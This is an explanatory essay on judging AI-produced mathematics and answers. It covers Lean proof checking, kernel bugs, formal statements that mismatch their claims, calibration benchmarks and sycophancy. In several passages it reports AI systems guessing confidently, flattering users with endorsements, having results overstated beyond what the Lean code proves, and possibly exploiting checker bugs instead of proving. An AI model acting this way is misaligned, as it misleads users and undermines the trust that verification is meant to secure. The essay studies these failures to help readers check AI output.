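The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there is". The statement reads "For any natural number n, there is a natural number k such that n + n equals 2 times k." In other words, doubling a number gives an even number. The second line is the proof. It uses n itself as k, so it has to show that n + n = 2n. The library theorem `two_mul` states that 2n = n + n, and `.symm` swaps the two sides.

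Lean first looks up the definitions of the symbols in the statement. Many of them come from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People and models usually write a short version of the proof, and Lean then fills in the details to produce a proof term, a single expression that spells out every step and names each earlier theorem it uses.

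A small program called the kernel works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the statement. In the example the two match. If the proof had used n + 1 as k, it would have had to show that n + n equals 2(n + 1). The theorem `two_mul n` doesn't show this, so the kernel would have rejected the proof.

A separate command lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, as *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) does for the statement 2 = 2. The command then lists the gap as an extra axiom.

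This process catches sign errors. Suppose a step replaces −(a − b) with −a − b. The proof term would need a theorem that these are always equal, and there isn't one, because with a = 3 and b = 1 they are −2 and −4. A later theorem that depends on the step would fail too. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however confident the author was.

Writing formal proofs used to take too long for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

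### Checking 17 million lines in a day

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI. The certification in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn.

| Question | What could go wrong | What the communities did |
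|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The theorem is true but isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Relied on Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Part of the proof is broken or missing | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | It proves one that looks the same but uses altered definitions | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
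| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with them.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then rechecked every file with Lean's kernel, and used nanoda, a kernel written independently in a different programming language, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. None of the checks found an error. He also explained in words why the formal statements mean what they should.

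In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT records that one checker hit its step limit in five files, then accepted them when he raised the limit. Older versions of two others gave no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. The results came from the checking programs, not Claude's opinion, so the checks weren't circular even though Claude had helped to find the proof. They also published what others need to repeat the checks, whereas a chatbot that says it has verified its own answer usually provides nothing comparable to rerun.

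On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it. Mathematicians still had very little to read. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 further claims that the guide doesn't prove, though the formal proof doesn't have this gap.

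### A false disproof that Lean accepted

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

The disproof was worthless. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug an hour after receiving a report of it.

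Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. He wrote that he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed (*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026)). Two days later, de Moura had some examples. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every bug that the search found. This only partly answers Paulson, because the bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from errors in proofs that people had relied on.

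Different proof checkers, like different language models, can make the same mistake. A checker called lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part from the kernel. To avoid such problems, Joachim Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. A version in another programming language, con-ron, guards against such bugs.

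Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent look for bugs like these instead of writing a real proof unless someone asked it to, though some people had feared this would happen. Lean's manual still recommends the strictest checks for AI proofs that nobody has reviewed. Once several up-to-date kernels have accepted a proof, a bug is much less likely than a formal statement that doesn't mean what people think it means.

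### When the formal statement says something else

The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". In words, the statement is "For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ." Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false.

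Mistakes that make a formal statement false tend to come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A formal statement that is weaker than the original is more dangerous, because it may be true and easier to prove. The kernel will then accept the proof, and the check won't show that the original problem is still unsolved.

One of OpenAI's October papers shows how this can mislead people. It claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but it isn't the whole conjecture. The paper may well be right, but anyone relying on its main claim has to trust the written proof. Of the 290 results with Lean code in the release, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never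 said that it did.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, from early December, needs the same care. A counterexample is a space that has the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but on which calculus works differently. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers go further and claim that there are infinitely many.

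Even people who know about this problem can overstate what they have proved. The website Artificial Wasteland used Buzzard's questions to audit its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, according to *The Footprint Moved*. One site's audit can't show how common such overstatement is elsewhere.

Some formal statements are also too long to check by eye. In the autumn the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works.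 If one of them described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't help with a statement that is too weak.

Seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, are worried about calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they warn that doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, unchecked definitions could cause such damage because every theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits the mistake.

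### Reading the Riemann hypothesis

The statement behind Alpöge's 17 million lines fits on one line. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis is about its zeros, the values of s at which ζ(s) = 0, and Mathlib's statement of it has five parts:

| In Lean | Read aloud |
|---|---|
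| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2 times a positive whole number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The symbol ℂ stands for the complex numbers, and ¬ means "not". Because n can be 0, n + 1 can be any positive whole number.

A reader can test a statement like this by removing one condition at a time, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does. The condition with −2 excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeta function is known to be zero. Without it the statement would be false, since the real parts of these zeros aren't 1/2.

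An early version of the formal statement lacked the condition that s is not 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem to David Loeffler, who had written the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns one. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false whether or not the actual hypothesis is true. The value is about −0.977, so the missing condition did no harm. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

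Assigned values cause more trouble for another generalisation, which concerns Dedekind zeta functions. Mathlib defines these only by a sum, and Lean assigns the sum the value 0 wherever it doesn't converge. All those points would count as zeros, so the obvious formal statement would be wrong. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal statements, leaves this generalisation out for that reason.

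Alpöge also proved a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Its formal statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. The small change from "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false. One of these functions sums 1/nˢ over odd n only, and equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s). It is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, which is about 9.06i, because 2⁻ˢ equals 1 there. The real part of this s is 0, not 1/2.

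None of this requires knowing the proof. All the statements in Alpöge's release, including the generalisation, come to about 20 lines. A reader has to trust Mathlib's definitions of terms such as `riemannZeta`, but many people use and review these. A reader can do less when a project has its own definitions, though trying 0, 1 and other extreme cases is still a good start. Someone who doesn't know Lean can ask which numbered theorem in the paper the code proves, which would have been enough to catch the mismatch over Lech's conjecture.

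### The ten results of August

In August OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for at least a decade. The company published Lean proofs of all ten, none containing `sorry`. The computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Mathematicians didn't have to look for a faulty step, but they still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

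The most prominent result concerns groups, which describe sets of symmetries. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and every group anyone had examined was sofic until Astra constructed one that was not.

A theorem that some group is not sofic depends heavily on the definition of "sofic". If the formal definition were a little too strict, some ordinary group might fail to meet it. The theorem would then be easy to prove and Lean's kernel would accept it, but Gromov's question would still be open. One way to test the definition is to prove in Lean that it includes groups already known to be sofic, such as all finite groups.

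Another of the ten results has the opposite weak point. Alain Connes conjectured in 1980 that each group in a certain rigid class can be identified from an algebra built from it. Astra found infinitely many different groups in this class that share one algebra. If the definition of the class were too loose, the theorem would be easy to prove, because mathematicians have long known of different groups outside the class that share an algebra. To know which mistake to look for, a reader has to understand what would make the theorem easier.

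Lean also can't show whether a result is important. Thomas Bloom, whose website OpenAI's staff had misread in October 2025, called the ten results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance counterexample. Within days, Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had done the work.

### Why Lean can't check most physics

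Lean can check that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. A physical theory also has to agree with experiments, and a proof can't show that it does. In September, for example, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and released a formal proof with it. The result is that, with a suitable outside force, a solution can blow up, meaning some quantity in it grows without limit in a finite time. This theorem about the equations doesn't show that real water could do the same, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth and water is made of molecules.

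A formal proof might not have caught the mistake in Steve Hsu's paper either. Lean could in principle have confirmed that GPT-5's equation gives the condition under which the order of two small steps doesn't matter. The mistake was to treat this condition as a test for faster-than-light signals. Lean would have exposed it only if Hsu had tried to prove that theories that pass the test don't allow such signals, and to state that claim he would first have had to define measurement and signalling formally. No proof of it exists, because Weinberg's theory passes the test and does allow faster-than-light signals.

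Much of physics is also hard to put into a formal language. Physicists drop terms they expect to be small and use approximations that work for reasons nobody has fully explained. Some of their most successful particle theories still lack a complete mathematical definition.

A Lean check can also make a new theory look more credible than it is, because the kernel doesn't check whether definitions match the English meanings of their names. A chatbot could define the "temporal resonance" of a number as the number added to itself, then use the short theorem about doubling to prove that temporal resonance is always even. Lean would accept the proof, and someone in Allan Brooks's position could truthfully say that a computer had checked a theorem about temporal resonance, even though the theorem has nothing to do with time.

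## How much a confident answer is worth as evidence

Few of the answers people quote from chatbots come with a computer-checked proof, so a reader who can't follow the argument has to go by how sure the model seems. The reader can look at how firm or hesitant the wording is, at any percentage the model states (usually because someone asked for one), or at whether the answers agree when the same question is asked several times in separate conversations. These signs help only if the model is right more often when it seems surer.

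### Ten made-up answers

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gives its confidence in each answer. These figures are illustrative.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, a researcher groups answers of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If two groups of equal size have gaps of 30 and 20 points, the calibration error is 25 points. Some studies square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, so that large gaps count for more. In this example, that gives √((30² + 20²)/2), or about 25.5 points.

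The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. With three right and two wrong answers at 90%, and two right and three wrong at 60%, the total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05. Dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.305. Lower is better, and a model that gave the same answers but stated 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25.

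A model that always said "50%" would also have a calibration error of zero, because half the answers were right, but its percentages wouldn't help anyone pick out the right ones. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Pairing each right answer in the table with each wrong one makes 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, and the other 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 15/25, or 0.6. Chance would give 0.5.

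### Stated percentages on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) tested models on 2,500 expert-written questions, with an emphasis on difficult mathematics. They prompted each model to give some reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report the squared version of calibration error. The table also includes later results from Scale AI, which helped create the exam, taken from the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the calibration error a model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

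| Model | Date | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | January 2025 | 8.5% | 73 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 65.6 |
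| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 54.1 |

In early 2025, GPT-4o typically gave its answers a confidence of around 90%, but less than 3% of them were right. Calibration errors have fallen a great deal since then, partly because a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error was 50, not much better than if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

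The leading model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026 answered 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at about 46.5%, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. So one model's stated confidence can be fairly informative even when that of an equally accurate model is nearly useless.

These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions, because the exam's organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. This excluded the questions those models answered correctly, where high confidence would have been justified. The oldest models are affected most, since the organisers used models of that generation to choose the questions.

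Mistakes in the reference solutions also make models look overconfident, because confident correct answers get marked wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the questions that needed revision, it fell from 74 to 45, while accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. The remaining errors are still large, so most of the overconfidence was real.

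### When repeated answers agree

Asking a model the same question more than once can expose a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Any one of these dates could have passed for a fact on its own, but the disagreement between them was reason to doubt them all.

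Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign that the answer is right. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter, which pushes every attempt towards the same kind of error. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

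Asking a model the same question several times is a good way to detect invented facts, because its wrong answers vary when it is guessing among many possibilities, such as when asked for someone's birthday. But it detects faulty reasoning poorly, because something in the question can mislead the model into the same wrong answer each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made the same mistake about an exploding projectile in all four attempts.

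Rewording the question is a harder test than repeating it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, now includes 120 questions that test this in one of its indexes. The company reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates a yes-or-no question, then measures how much the model's probabilities change.

Models also differ in how often they can repeat a success. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images, three times each. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November, was right all three times on 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra on 101. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the best ones were much more consistent. One impressive answer from a weaker model is therefore a poor guide to whether it would be right again.

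### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 of them right. On a test that counts only right answers, the guessing model scores 68 despite its 32 wrong answers, and the cautious one scores 60. If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model scores 36 and the cautious one still scores 60.

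Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four other benchmarks and points out that the problem is worse when developers train on such questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an automatic reward gives zero to any response without the right number, including an honest "I don't know".

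Several school and university entrance exams have discouraged guessing by deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance p of being right is above the threshold t, because p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) simplifies to p > t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, as in the October batch of First Proof, and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

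Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence threshold for answering, because the right level of caution depends on it. This would also help readers, since if a well-calibrated model declines whenever its confidence is below 90%, at least 90% of the answers it gives will be right. But the instruction alone isn't enough, as the three birthdays show.

### A test that deducts points for errors

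*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions, without search or other tools. The questions cover law, health, business, software and the humanities as well as science and mathematics. One of them, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The models were told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

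The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. A model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025 only three models scored higher than that, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is larger than it looks because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Readers can also use the published figures to work out the outcomes per 100 questions.

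| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 93% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

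The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, including those it declined or got partly right. This is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. In 2025 the rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which declined far more often. But most of Haiku's answers were wrong, and the table shows that they were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's.

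Cautious models can also decline too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small models on some questions they should be able to answer and others they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined everything in the second group but also refused 36% of the first, while Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the second group. Among the leading models, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 4%, but its score implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

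All of this concerns facts recalled from memory. A model that can search, or that works out its answer, may do much better, as GPT-6 Astra did on the physics calculations in TheoPhysEval.

### How wording and length affect readers

Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a percentage unless asked, so most readers judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how well people do this. Its 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

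In the first experiment, participants read the models' normal explanations and overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Their discrimination was 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as in the made-up example above. The models' internal probabilities discriminated much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. So the internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but hardly any of it reached the participants.

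In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and to explain their answers at length, briefly or not at all. Participants trusted the confident versions more. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which isn't a clear difference.

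Hesitant wording can be just as misleading as confident wording. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Wording became more useful when it matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the estimates where a participant had seen hesitant wording for a doubtful answer or confident wording for a likely one. The calibration and discrimination of the estimates both improved. The participants' own answers did not improve, because they could tell that the model's answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

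The models in this study are now very old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately. The findings about readers are less likely to become outdated. But most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. A specialist reading about their own field should do better.

### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning before the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages users to defer to the answer, because a series of steps looks like the work of a careful person. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". The paper cites evidence that even explanations with random content can increase people's trust in an AI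 system.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking a model for its reasons. They argue for this without running an experiment, and they accept that seeing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make people defer to it more.

The warning against being reassured by a model's explanation applies poorly to mathematics. If every step in a derivation is valid, the conclusion follows, whether or not the model found it that way, so asking for the steps gives the reader something to check. The warning applies better to verdicts such as "this theory is promising because it unifies several ideas", where the reasons sound sensible but nobody can test them. It also applies to anyone who is reassured by seeing a derivation but doesn't read it.

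### How far an endorsement should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Applying it to a model's endorsement of a claim requires three numbers: how likely the claim was to be right beforehand, how often the model endorses right claims, and how often it endorses wrong ones. The figures in the following examples are illustrative.

Suppose that one amateur theory of physics in 10,000 is right, and that a model endorses 95% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones. Out of a million theories, the model endorses 95 of the 100 right ones and 299,970 of the 999,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 300,065 endorsed theories, or about 0.03%, are right.

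The endorsement has made the theory about three times as likely to be right, because the model endorses 95% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. The theory is still very unlikely to be right, because its chance was tiny to begin with. The endorsement would be stronger evidence if the model endorsed fewer wrong theories. Endorsing more of the right ones would hardly help, because it already endorses nearly all of them.

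| Wrong theories endorsed | Chance that an endorsed theory is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 49% |

If repeated endorsements were independent, each would multiply the theory's odds of being right by about 3.2, so eight would bring it to an even chance. Allan Brooks collected more than 50 reassurances from ChatGPT, but they came from one conversation and shared its errors. Steve Hsu's paper showed that endorsements from different models can share errors too.

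The same reasoning applies to criticism. Suppose that 5% of the proofs in a journal have a serious flaw, and that a model, when asked where the mistake is, claims to find one in 90% of the flawed proofs and 60% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it objects to 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 570 of the 950 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 5% to about 7%. Karagila's readers would have been in roughly this position if they had seen only ChatGPT's verdict.

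A model's agreement is strong evidence when the problem is a well-posed calculation. Suppose a student has worked out a number, thinks it has an even chance of being right, and gives a model the problem without revealing the number. If the student's number is right, say the model gets the same one 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the model is unlikely to make an error that leads to exactly the same number, so say this happens 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 such students, 450 would have a right answer matched and 5 would have a wrong one matched. A match therefore raises the chance of being right from 50% to about 99%.

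The match is such strong evidence because a wrong answer could be any of countless numbers, while a verdict on a theory is often just yes or no. The student also started from even odds instead of 1 in 10,000. But a match is much weaker evidence if the student shows the model the number first. If the model then agrees with 30% of wrong numbers, a match raises the chance that the student is right only to 75%.

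### Quoted answers are a selection

These calculations assume that the person asked once and would have reported any answer, but someone who wants an endorsement can keep asking until they get one. With the same illustrative figures, a person with a wrong theory who asks up to five times has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of getting an endorsement. A person with a right theory almost certainly gets one. A screenshot of an endorsement is then nearly worthless as evidence, because it raises the chance that the theory is right only from 0.01% to 0.012%.

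This assumes the five answers are independent. Answers about the same theory tend to be similar, so repeating the question would succeed less often on its own. But authors can also reword the question, switch to another model or argue until the chatbot agrees. They may quote the one encouraging sentence from an answer that goes on to list serious objections. Many do this without meaning to deceive, because they take agreement as a sign that the model has finally understood.

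Selection also happens when everyone asks the model only once. If people whose theories are rejected don't post about it, a forum fills up with endorsements. Each endorsement is still as much evidence as before, but readers can't tell how much without knowing how often the model rejects theories, which they can't learn from the forum.

None of this matters for a result that readers can check. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge announced, so readers don't need to know how many failed attempts came before it.

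## When it is reasonable to take a model's word

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a patient listening to a doctor. Philosophers have argued for decades about when someone in that position may believe what they hear. Most of this work concerns human experts, and only some of it applies to language models.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done every part of the work. If each had believed only what they could verify themselves, nobody would have known the result. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. His principle is that if you have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reason to believe the claim too.

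Hardwig also remarked that he believed many things without evidence, which makes trust in experts seem blind. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people depend on experts but denies that this leaves them without evidence. If an expert's word is evidence, it can be strong or weak, and the listener needs a way to tell which.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

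In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinion of people qualified to judge expertise (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thought novices who couldn't follow specialised arguments could still notice which expert answered objections better. This sign is nearly useless with a chatbot, because a source that never runs out of fluent replies can seem to be winning when it is wrong. ChatGPT, for example, had a reply to every objection Karagila raised to its false claim about his proof.

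An argument is still valuable if the reader can check it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to assess a disputed issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. Mathematics is a partial exception. Many people who could never have found the Jacobian counterexample can confirm that it sends two points to the same place, though they are then no longer taking anyone's word for it.

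The **agreement of other experts** counts only to the extent that they judge independently. In Goldman's example, a disciple endorses whatever his guru says, so his endorsement adds nothing. Asking the same model again in the same conversation adds almost as little. Models from different companies are more independent, but several of them did not catch what was wrong with Hsu's paper. A specialist's agreement or a published proof adds more, because a person and a model are less likely than two models to make the same mistake.

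**Credentials** mean less for a model than for a person. A hard exam is informative about students because those who pass can usually do related things it didn't cover. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, point out that such exams rest on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised a huge library of examples, which a model may have done. A model's credentials can also be very narrow. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the calculations in TheoPhysEval but failed most of its attempts at research projects, a gap that would be strange in a physicist.

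A chatbot can be biased even though it has no career to protect. A sycophantic model favours the view of whoever is asking, so two people on opposite sides of an argument can both come away with its support. This differs from the bias of a consultant paid by a drug company, who favours the company whoever asks. Novices can therefore reduce a chatbot's bias by not revealing which answer they want.

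Goldman thought that **track records** might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Track records are the best evidence for chatbots too, and in one respect they work better than for people, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to every model. But each record covers only one version of a model, with particular settings, on one type of question. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

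Users can also test a model on questions whose answers they already know. Ten right answers out of ten are only modest reassurance, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of such tests. Thirty out of thirty would make an error rate above 10% unlikely. The test questions have to resemble the one in dispute, since getting thirty integrals right is little evidence that a model can judge a theory of time.

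### Testimony or an instrument reading

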